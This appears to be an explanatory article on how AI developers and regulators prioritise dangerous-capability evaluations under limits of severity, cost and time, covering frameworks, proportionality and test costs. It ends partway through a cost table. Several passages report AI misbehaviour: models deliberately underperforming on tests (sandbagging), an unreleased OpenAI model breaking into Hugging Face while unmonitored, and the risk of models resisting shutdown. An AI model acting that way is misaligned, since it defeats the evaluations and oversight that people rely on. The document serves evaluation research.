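# How AI evaluations are prioritised under limits of cost, time and severity, and what is disclosed about it

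## What does it mean to prioritise the evaluation of an AI system?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a post by Claude developer Anthropic, says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Developers use evaluation results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to ship with it and what to work on next.

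Nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything. The same model can explain virology, write code that breaks into a server, advise a grieving person and work unattended for hours, and each use has countless variants. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* that its researchers cannot put a model in every environment it might encounter, so they rely on tests and observations in narrower settings as proxies.

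Prioritising the evaluation of an AI system means choosing which criteria to test, in what order and with how much effort. A criterion is a capability or behaviour that a test is meant to measure, together with the standard for judging the result. Prioritisation matters most for dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could enable serious harm, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Propensity evaluations test what a model is inclined to do. A model may be able to write ransomware but refuse every request for it, and capability evaluators are concerned with the ability because refusals can fail.

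### From a decision to a test

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a good test starts with the decision somebody has to make, well before any testing. In their example, a decision maker must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might enable software developers with no cybersecurity expertise to attack critical infrastructure.

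The authors first define the decision. In their example, experts will weigh the results before anyone decides on deployment, and the decision maker cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction. These limits remove some work, because nobody needs to build a nuclear scenario if the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants.

The threat model comes next. It describes who could use the model to cause which harm, and by what steps. The example could cover any developer who might attack any site. Gekker and colleagues keep every type of infrastructure but narrow the attackers to insiders, i.e. developers who work for the infrastructure's operators. This excludes many potential attackers, such as a developer who attacks a water utility from another country, however much the AI system might help them.

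The authors derive the capability to test from the threat model. Most attacks take several skills, and they advise evaluators to pick those that would make a critical difference: a skill that attackers need but lack, the hardest part of the job, or anything that lets an attacker operate at much larger scale. An insider can already program and knows the site, so they rule out general programming and external reconnaissance (researching a target from outside). They choose lateral movement, the ability to get from one machine to more important ones on the same network while still running malicious code. They rule out reconnaissance only because their threat model excludes outsiders, so an evaluator who included outsiders would have to reconsider testing it.

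Then someone must set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Gekker and colleagues set it at code that, in 10% of attempts, moves through the network and causes damage, such as wiping the server it runs on. They offer the 10% as a working assumption and do not derive it. The risk it implies depends on the threat model. If attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures, an insider with a 10% success rate would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in seven tries.

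*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, distinguishes capability thresholds from two other kinds. Risk thresholds state an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm in numbers, and compute thresholds treat the processing power used in training as a rough early proxy for ability. Gekker and colleagues prefer capability thresholds because experts can agree on whether a model has crossed one. They also want experts to agree before the test on what would count as crossing it. Drawing the line well is much harder once the scores are in and a deployment decision depends on the answer.

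The last link is the task that stands in for the capability. Evaluators won't test a model on a working power station, so they build a substitute, which always measures something slightly different. Another of the paper's examples is finding security flaws in software. Evaluators can give a model flawed code and count a success when it exploits the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. If the code appeared in the model's training data, the model may reproduce a memorised answer. If the model can search the internet, it may find someone else's write-up of the flaw. Cutting off internet access prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have the internet. A reader who sees only a percentage next to the words "vulnerability research" cannot tell which version the evaluators ran.

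Practice is less orderly than this. The British government's AI Security Institute wrote *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* before it took its present name in February 2025. It described a longer-term ambition to tie every capability threshold to a set of tests and to fix in advance which results would count as crossing it. At that stage, its mapping of routes to harm already guided which tests it built.

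### Kinds of test

The cheapest test is a set of multiple-choice or open-ended questions that a computer can grade. The grader is often another language model using an expert-written rubric. Evaluators can run such sets across many subjects in days. The AI Security Institute warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, because answering exam questions differs from how people use these systems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, notes in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automating tests pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. Evaluators then set some of their priorities by what is convenient to test.

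In agent tasks, evaluators give the model tools and software that lets it act repeatedly, then ask it to finish a job of many steps. In cybersecurity, the usual format is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Evaluators often take these challenges from human competitions, so the selection reflects what the organisers thought was worth including. Gekker and colleagues point out that some puzzles in CSAW, a much-used competition, have little to do with security. One of them requires only a standard search through a maze, so solving it doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

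In red-teaming, experts interact with a model to probe its abilities or break its safeguards. The AI Security Institute's experts sometimes work through the fixed steps of a particular crime, and sometimes start from an open goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. They learn more per hour than they would from a question set, but they cover less, and the institute usually tests each scenario only once.

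An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. It comes closest to testing the main concern in most misuse threat models, that the model makes a person more dangerous than an internet search already does. Uplift studies are also slow, because researchers must recruit participants and design tasks that are harmless but still informative about harm. The institute judges it impractical to run such studies for every domain of concern.

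The score on any of these depends on how hard the evaluators worked to get it. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, extra training on similar tasks, more computation per answer, or the removal of safeguards. Without it, a low score might mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators didn't try hard enough. The AI Security Institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated user might. Evaluators can also overestimate a model's ability if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score. The International Network therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, holding back 20–30% of the items for the final run.

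### Who runs the tests

Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing happens inside the companies. External evaluators include government institutes, nonprofits such as METR (AI agents) and SecureBio (biological risks), and, more recently, the consulting firm Accenture. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites an estimate that there are only a few dozen such organisations worldwide.

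An outside evaluator can in principle set its own priorities, and the AI Security Institute counts the freedom to choose which risks to test among the main benefits of independence. That freedom depends on access. When OpenAI named four outside assessors in November 2026, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that one of them, Transluce, could see only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved beforehand. An assessor on those terms can rank its own concerns but can investigate only those that OpenAI's approved access allows. Access can be wider. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

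### Which capabilities, how deeply, and what counts as worrying

Prioritisation involves three distinct choices. The first is which capabilities to test, such as lateral movement rather than reconnaissance in the running example. The second is how deeply to test each one, including the kind of test, the number of tasks and the effort spent on elicitation. The third is what result would count as worrying, such as the 10% success rate.

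Evaluations vary widely in depth. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers may stop testing if a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model they have already judged safe. If it scores higher, they can test whether it supplies a particular skill whose absence holds novices back, such as laboratory technique. They can go further by simulating long stretches of an attack, with and without the model. The AI Security Institute planned a similar escalation, in which surprising results at one level would trigger the next. Its tests ranged from automated ones that take a few days to expert work and uplift studies that can take several weeks. This approach saves a lot of effort if the quick tests catch the dangerous models, but the institute regarded whether they do as an open scientific question.

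An evaluator can get one of the three choices right and another wrong. A developer might choose the right capability but spend only an afternoon testing it, or might test for months without saying what score would have changed its plans. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes the second complaint about the biology results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. He agrees with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the next biology threshold, but he wants to know what higher score would have shown that it had.

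Severity, cost and time constrain all of these choices. Evaluators direct effort towards the worst possible harms, and the AI Security Institute's rule of thumb was to focus on critical risks with the greatest potential for harm. Every test takes money, computation and scarce expert labour, so evaluators have to weigh what they would learn from it against the resources it would use. A release date often determines how long they have.

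There is no agreed rule for trading these off. Gekker and colleagues observe that one excellent test rarely supports a conclusion and that many poor ones usually don't either. They let the balance depend on the decision at hand. In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network calls it an open question what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise.

### Disclosing results and disclosing priorities

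When developers release a major model they usually publish a model report, a document on the model's tests and risks, which they also call a system card or model card. (The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "Model Report" for a document that goes to the regulator.)

A hypothetical developer publishes an evaluation report for a model called Heron. Heron answered 62% of 300 biology questions correctly and solved 11 of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and two days of red-teaming found no serious failure. The developer accurately reports every score from every test it ran, with error bars. It does not mention that it never tested Heron's knowledge of chemical weapons because its only chemist had left, or that it dropped a planned uplift study to save money. It also leaves out that Heron got only one attempt at each security challenge, with a standard prompt, because release was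 nine days away. Nobody had decided before the tests how many solved challenges would count as a high score.

That developer has disclosed all of its results but none of its priorities. Disclosing its priorities would mean telling the reader what it tested, how deeply, what it left untested, and why. A reader who knew this would treat 11 out of 40 as closer to a lower bound than an upper bound, and would not be reassured by the absence of chemistry results. The reasons for the omissions matter as much as the omissions themselves. If the developer had skipped the chemistry tests because a stronger model had recently failed all of them, the report would have the same gap, but the gap would be far less alarming.

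In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) takes two questions from the critical reading of scientific papers, which are what the researchers measured and what claims those measurements support. The Heron report states what each test measured. It cannot support the claim that Heron is safe, and readers can't tell how far short it falls without the facts it leaves out.

Disclosures of priorities can be short. NPR reports that SecureBio, which tested OpenAI's Astra model before release, stated that it had agreed to five business days, received four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. A developer can also commit in advance to justifying what it leaves untested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which required the company to make a compelling case that no untested threat model carried substantial risk. Such a commitment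 is rare and valuable, but the reviewers gave the framework only 25% for how precisely it defined its method, partly because it did not explain how the company would make that case.

Developers have decent reasons to withhold some of this information. Anthropic argues that some of the information behind its safety work is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, and the AI Security Institute notes that detailed threat models often draw on highly sensitive material about routes to harm. A developer can partly address this with an attestation, a third party's statement that it has seen the details withheld from the public. But the reasons for withholding apply much more strongly to a step-by-step account of an attack than to a statement that nobody tested the system for chemical weapons risks.

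## How does the severity of possible harm decide which capabilities are tested?

Developers decide much of what they will test before a particular model exists, through safety frameworks. These are published policies that name the risks a company considers most severe and set capability thresholds and safeguards for each. Developers are likely to test the capabilities covered by a framework at every major release, but may only do some research on others or mention them briefly in the usage policy.

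The frameworks change often. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect that July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, while its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how it meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation", but in August it announced that it was rewriting that document. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had concluded the document no longer fitted the systems it was building.

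### OpenAI's five criteria

The Preparedness Framework contains an explicit selection rule. It starts from a definition of severe harm: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
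- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the comparison.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

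Three categories currently meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures them for every release that could plausibly reach a new threshold. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

Biology is an example of an area that meets the criteria. OpenAI does not publish an assessment against each criterion, but its threat model and tests provide the material for one. In the causal path, someone with basic technical training wants to make a known pathogen, lacks the practical knowledge, and gets it from the model. OpenAI can measure how much a model helps because it has expert-written tests for five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory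 work. A deliberate outbreak could kill thousands, and nobody can recall a contagious pathogen once it is spreading. The harm is net new if novices could not have caused it with the tools of 2021, a comparison that OpenAI includes in its High threshold.

The fixed comparison year helps OpenAI detect the combined effect of small improvements across many models. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, these improvements could eventually enable a novice to make a weapon without any single model appearing to add much.

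Severity also affects which tests take priority within a category. OpenAI prioritises biological evaluations over chemical ones because biological threats could do more damage, and it uses the biological results as indicators for the whole category. A reassuring rating for "biological and chemical" capability may therefore be based mainly on biological results.

OpenAI gives five more capabilities the lesser status of Research Category: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capability. It uses this status when a capability needs more threat modelling before anyone can measure it rigorously, or when it does no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. The company promises to develop threat models and tests for these capabilities, and to share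 summaries of its findings where feasible. It does not promise to measure them at each release, and they have no High or Critical threshold.

Research Categories can still affect the tracked ones. For example, if a model sandbags, OpenAI plans either to find a way to elicit the hidden ability or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true score.

### Why persuasion lost its tracked status

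Until April 2025 OpenAI also tracked persuasion. It removed persuasion from version 2 of the framework entirely, rather than making it a Research Category. OpenAI now handles it through other means, including the Model Spec (its document on how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI says it made this change because many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling AI-generated content, and because persuasion risks do not meet the framework's criteria, which cover only severe harms as OpenAI defines them.

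OpenAI does not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Persuasion probably meets the measurability criterion, since researchers can compare what people believe before and after they talk to a model. It may or may not meet the net-new criterion. Propagandists ran influence operations long before language models, but a fall in cost counts under this criterion, so a model that did the work of a thousand writers for a few dollars might qualify.

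Severity is the hardest criterion for persuasion to meet. A manipulated election may not kill anybody, and its harm is difficult to price. A threat model can include thousands of deaths, for example if the model incites communal violence, but that outcome depends on the decisions of many people, so it is harder to establish how the model would cause it. Persuasion also does poorly on the last criterion because opinions usually shift over weeks or months, which leaves time for a rebuttal. However, an election is very hard to rerun once the winner has taken office.

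Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety and security experts were split over OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework. Some praised its clearer risk categories and its emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas.

The decision still stood in May 2026. The Frontier Governance Framework lists "harmful manipulation" among its risks but sets no capability levels for it, while it sets three for cyber offence. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may address it better than tests before release. The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework could change this, but Constantin attributes the rewrite to two events that did not involve persuasion. One was a finding that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached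 the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the other was a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model during testing. Meanwhile, OpenAI has kept using its threshold ratings, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported one in November 2026.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) describes this as the risk that someone could misuse a model with powerful manipulative abilities to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts. A DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed a new suite of evaluations for it, with human participants.

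Google DeepMind (2025) also says that its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity, and that it sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, which the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as levels at which, without further mitigations, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. These are levels of ability within a domain, whereas OpenAI's Tracked Categories are whole domains.

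OpenAI and DeepMind both rank risks by severity but disagree about whether manipulation belongs on the list. This may be partly because they measure harm differently. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and dollars, which capture the harm from manipulation poorly. DeepMind defines the risk by changes in people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, so a stolen election can count as severe without being converted into a number of casualties.

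According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set capability levels and the mitigations each would require, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put those mitigations in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 has main sections on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and on Risk Reports, and discusses the old safety levels in an appendix.

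### The EU Code's list

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, combines a fixed list with an open-ended search. Companies that sign must always assess four specified systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
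- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The documents treat the same risks quite differently.

| Risk | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | European Commission, EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Three tiers | Misuse domain | Specified |
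| Nuclear and radiological | Research Category | Listed, threat models in development | Misuse domain | Specified |
| Cyber | Tracked | Three tiers | Misuse domain | Specified |
| Manipulation | Left out | Listed, no tiers | Misuse domain | Specified |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked, related capabilities in research | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Covered under machine-learning R&D and misalignment | Specified |

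Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. They start from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, the concentration of power, and risks to privacy and public mental health. Signatories then consider the nature of each possible risk. A systemic risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale through the products and services that use the model.

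Six further characteristics contribute to the judgement: whether the risk grows with a model's capabilities, whether it grows with the model's reach, whether it can materialise faster than anyone can respond, whether it can set off other risks, whether the damage is hard to reverse, and whether a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm. A risk does not need all six. OpenAI requires a risk to meet its speed and irreversibility criterion to be included, whereas the Code treats the same properties as factors to weigh.

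Emotional dependence on chatbots would probably not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but under the Code it falls within public mental health, and it could affect a huge number of people. However, it develops slowly, and a signatory could argue that it is not specific to the most advanced models because weaker ones cause it too. The Code requires the company to consider whether the risk qualifies, but the company makes the first judgement. OpenAI's public summary of its approach under the Code names only the four specified risks.

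Companies have less discretion over the specified risks. For each one, signatories to the Code must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one above the model's present level. They may use another kind of criterion only for other risks. They must also evaluate the model for each specified risk and estimate the probability and severity of harm. OpenAI's public document contains no tier for manipulation, which is one of the specified risks, and OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it. The public version falls short of what the Code describes, though the full framework, which the regulator receives, may contain more.

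### Judging severity before the evidence exists

The frameworks rank harms that mostly haven't happened. OpenAI's rule requires a plausible causal path and threat model, which experts can produce by argument alone. Under the Code, a company may express its estimate as a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Two competent teams could fill in that matrix differently, and no data would show which team was right.

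OpenAI argues that experience with deployed models is a poor guide to a new kind of catastrophe, so developers may need strong safeguards against harms that have never occurred. The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and directs signatories to consider trends in adoption and research. This is a good argument for acting on weak evidence, but it does not make the ranking more accurate. A developer that underestimates a risk will still test and monitor it too little.

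In 2026 OpenAI underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that this was why monitoring was not running on it. The timing of the Preparedness Framework rewrite also suggests that OpenAI guessed too low. In April 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes it as still rewriting the framework after determining that Astra might have reached that level. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had.

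The numbers in a severity definition don't determine the tests either. The Frontier Governance Framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Its threshold is dozens of times lower than the Preparedness Framework's for deaths and hundreds of times lower for losses. An AI-assisted attack on hospitals that killed 200 people would easily meet the first framework's definition but fall far short of the second's. Yet the two documents define capability levels for biology and cyber in nearly the same words. The severity definition seems to determine which domains are included, while the capability thresholds within a domain come from another source, presumably expert judgement about what attackers lack.

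### When a grave risk has no test

Requiring risks to be measurable can exclude a grave risk because nobody has built a test for it. In the clearest case, OpenAI moved nuclear capability down to a Research Category in 2025, even though few harms are more severe than those from nuclear weapons. It argued that developers cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting because the knowledge needed for a working weapon is classified. It added that anyone building a weapon would face physical barriers, such as getting hold of fissile material.

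The first argument is about OpenAI's ability to investigate the risk, so it would apply just as well if models were making nuclear weapons much easier to build. The second is about how likely the risk is, which is a reasonable ground for giving it lower priority.

The rule still has a practical justification, because a threshold that nobody can measure cannot trigger anything, and a developer's promise to track such a risk would mean very little. OpenAI also continues to work on these risks by checking that its models refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, and it says it will consult the US government on how to assess nuclear risks.

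The Code reverses the order by listing a specified risk whether or not a good test exists, then requiring the signatory to produce one. It mentions "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which are tests that stand in for ones nobody can run openly. Listing the risk first seems the better design for grave risks, because a missing test becomes a visible failure that someone has to fix. It doesn't guarantee a test, as OpenAI's entry on manipulation shows.

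Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, makes the problem worse. OpenAI lists it as a Research Category partly because the methods for measuring it are immature, but it could invalidate the tests in all three tracked categories.

### Frequent, lesser harms

Concentrating on catastrophe can also draw testing away from harms that are individually small but frequent. Suppose one misuse of a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 5,000 people, and another kills one person in each of 200 incidents a year. The expected toll is five deaths a year from the first and 200 from the second, but only the first meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

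OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. For example, it continues to study how persuasive its models are and how they affect emotional well-being.

The stronger defence is that frequent harms leave evidence, so a company can notice the first few cases after release and respond, but it cannot safely learn about a pandemic that way. Tests before release are therefore most useful for sudden or irreversible harms, which are roughly the harms that OpenAI's fifth criterion selects. OpenAI makes a related argument when it prefers monitoring to pre-release tests for manipulation. That argument holds only where the company can see how people use the model, so it fails once a developer has published a model's weights and anyone can run a copy privately.

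Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to publishing its capability evaluations for each Tracked Category when it makes a major release. Persuasion is no longer a Tracked Category, so this commitment no longer covers it. The argument for removing it is about when to look for the harm, and doesn't justify disclosing less about it.

### Which frameworks explain their choices

The Code gives a rule and a list of four specified risks. It says that these four follow from the types, characteristics and sources of risk it sets out and from international approaches, but it does not argue for each one separately. For example, it does not explain why the list includes manipulation but not public mental health. A signatory gives its reasoning about further risks mainly to the regulator.

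Google DeepMind has published its domains, its capability levels and the principle that its response should be proportionate to severity. Anthropic's policy has separate provisions on the contents, redaction and external review of Risk Reports, so a reader who wants Anthropic's assessment of particular risks has to read those reports as well as the policy.

OpenAI publishes its rule for choosing capabilities and some of the judgements behind it. The Preparedness Framework explains why OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category, why other forms of autonomy need more research, why it gave nuclear capability lower priority and why it removed persuasion. The paragraph on nuclear weapons is specific enough for a nuclear physicist to identify any wrong step, but the explanation for persuasion is less clear. OpenAI argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions without saying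 which criterion the risks fail, so a critic has to guess which one to dispute. OpenAI also doesn't list the capabilities it considered but never included.

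## How does cost decide which tests are run?

A severity ranking shows which capabilities a developer should worry about most, but not how to test them. A laboratory uplift study reveals more about biological risk than a question set, but it takes money and staff that the developer could use for other tests.

EU law also raises the question of how much testing is enough. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, while proportionality, a general principle of EU law, limits how much a regulator can demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) applies that principle to AI testing. The paper grew out of workshops organised by the European Commission's AI Office, where Mougan and Morlock work, though all the authors write in a personal capacity.

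### Suitable, necessary and balanced

Mougan and colleagues apply the EU's principle of proportionality to a regulator's demand that a developer run a particular evaluation. Under this principle, the demand must be suitable, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim with at least a minimum of effectiveness. It must also be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work as well, and balanced, meaning that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

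Suitability depends on informational value, which is how much an evaluation tells us about the risk it targets. The authors propose four marks of it:

- **Realistic:** the evaluation reflects real conditions, including messy inputs, incomplete information and human behaviour.
- **Sensitive:** the score changes when the model's ability changes. An evaluation that every model passes, or that no model can begin to solve, fails here.
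- **Specific:** the evaluation measures something that the risk depends on, such as a step in an attack.
- **Rigorous:** the evaluation follows measurement science, so that it measures what it claims to and gives reliable results.

An evaluation can have each of these to varying degrees. The paper leaves the question of how much of each is enough to case-by-case judgement, with advice from scientists.

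An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden consists of the evaluation's intrusiveness and the resources it uses. Intrusiveness is how far the evaluation interferes with the developer's business, infrastructure or users, for example by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model. Developing an evaluation takes design work and data, and running it takes computation, time and people.

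One paper plots each evaluation as a point on a chart of effectiveness against burden. One method can supply many points, because running only 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks is less burdensome but also less informative than running them all. If a three-week evaluation is less informative than a two-week one, the regulator has no reason to require the longer one and can rule it out. The evaluations left after all such cases are ruled out form the Pareto frontier, where each evaluation is more effective than every less burdensome one.

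The regulator can rule out fewer evaluations than the chart suggests, because informational value has several dimensions. If one evaluation is more realistic and another more rigorous, neither is clearly better, so the regulator keeps both. Mougan and colleagues accept that no single number can settle such comparisons. They say that where the evidence is insufficient, someone has to make a value judgement about whether the difference matters for the risk in question.

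In deciding how much testing to require, the regulator should consider the latest estimate of the model's risk, how confident anyone can be in that estimate, how heavy the burden is given the developer's size and release strategy, and how far the developer's constraints are of its own making. A company that has promised customers a launch next week would have a weak claim that a two-week evaluation is too burdensome. Making allowances for size is harder to defend, since a small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's.

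A developer that decides for itself faces the same trade-off, but it pays for all of the testing while other people would suffer most of the harm from misuse. It could therefore apply all three conditions in good faith and still choose a cheaper evaluation than a regulator would.

### Three evaluations of one cyber risk

Mougan and colleagues consider a case where a malicious actor uses a model to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. They compare three existing methods, HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym. In each, the model works step by step in a controlled environment to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The researchers judge all three specific and realistic enough for this scenario, though none covers every kind of cyberattack (all three omit codebreaking, for instance).

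HonestCyberEval is the cheapest test to run. It is self-contained and uses a simple loop that lets the model try again. Its designers inserted the vulnerabilities, and the model is shown the code that contains them. Real attackers get no such help, so success is only weak evidence of danger. Failure is more informative, because a model that can't exploit a flaw after being shown the relevant code is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided.

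BountyBench more closely matches the conditions in which security experts work. Its tasks cover more of the attack process, so evaluators can see where a model gets stuck, and models are less likely to score near zero or near the maximum. However, evaluators have to set up and coordinate several systems and pay for more computation.

Of the three evaluations, CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of vulnerabilities, and it tests the whole process from discovery to exploitation. It also has more instances of the same task, which makes its results statistically stronger. The authors think it is probably the most expensive.

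The paper concludes that HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym all belong on the cost-effectiveness frontier. Each offers a level of effectiveness that the other two can't reach as cheaply, so each is necessary at that level. A regulator would then choose among them in the balancing step, and might require HonestCyberEval by default and BountyBench or CyberGym if there are signs of higher risk.

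The case gives no costs in money or hours and no effectiveness scores, so the positions of the three methods are expert judgement. The authors treat comparing evaluations as an open research problem and ask researchers who build evaluations to document both effectiveness and burden.

### Starting with the cheapest test

The default in the cyber case is an example of tiered testing, a form of escalation that the AI Security Institute also planned. Mougan and colleagues argue that a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed in the real world, so testing can stop there. Evaluators test further if the result is inconclusive, the model gets nearly everything right, or the risk looks higher than expected. They stop once they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. The EU Code's provision for "lighter-touch" evaluations follows the same logic.

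A screening test saves more when almost any dangerous model would pass it, because a failure is then a good reason to skip further tests. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model could give a novice serious help with a pathogen. They have a question set that a model with this ability would pass 30% of the time and a model without it would never pass. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops only from 10% to about 7%, which is a poor reason to stop testing. If a model with the ability would pass 95% of the time, the same failure would bring the chance down to about half a percent.

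Some cheap tests aren't easier versions of the real task, so a low score on them doesn't show that a model would fail at the task itself. For example, a model that can't recall obscure facts about viruses might still be good at working out why a novice's experiment failed.

Poor elicitation can also produce a misleading failure, and evaluators may be tempted to skimp on it when a test is meant to be cheap. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. When METR (2026) ran the same tasks in two software frameworks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in one and 78 in the other. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the difference in o3's underlying task scores was statistically significant. Coefficient Giving, which funds research on evaluations, cites a study in which fine-tuning improved GPT-4's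 performance by 26 percentage points. A model that deliberately underperforms would also end the inquiry early.

Researchers don't yet know how well cheap tests predict the results of expensive ones, so a figure such as the 95% above is a guess. Coefficient Giving wants to fund research on this, partly because the answer could help evaluators identify when a costly evaluation is worth running.

Cheap screening tests stop saving money once models pass them, because evaluators then have to run further tests. One of the people who ran a large uplift study writes in a post published by METR (2026) that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Developers could previously cite below-expert scores as evidence that the risk was low. Strong models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so the cheap tests can no longer rule the risk out.

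The more expensive test can produce a different result from the cheaper one. The uplift study, which the post's author ran with the research group Active Site, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or the internet alone. They spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. The models showed signs of helping with individual steps but had no significant effect on whether participants completed all three core tasks. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on computer-based tasks, novices with models outperformed experts as well as novices with only the internet.

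These results are compatible, because working out what to do at a computer is different from doing it at a laboratory bench. But a developer that ran only the computer-based study would probably have been more worried. The laboratory study may understate what models can do, its author warns, because participants were still learning to use them and 40% never uploaded an image.

### What the tests cost

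Few evaluators publish what their tests cost. The figures that exist cover different things, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Test | Published cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site laboratory uplift study | $1.9 million, four people for over a year | METR |
| LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark | $2.9 million | METR |
| VCT, a virology benchmark | $0.4 million (estimate) | METR |

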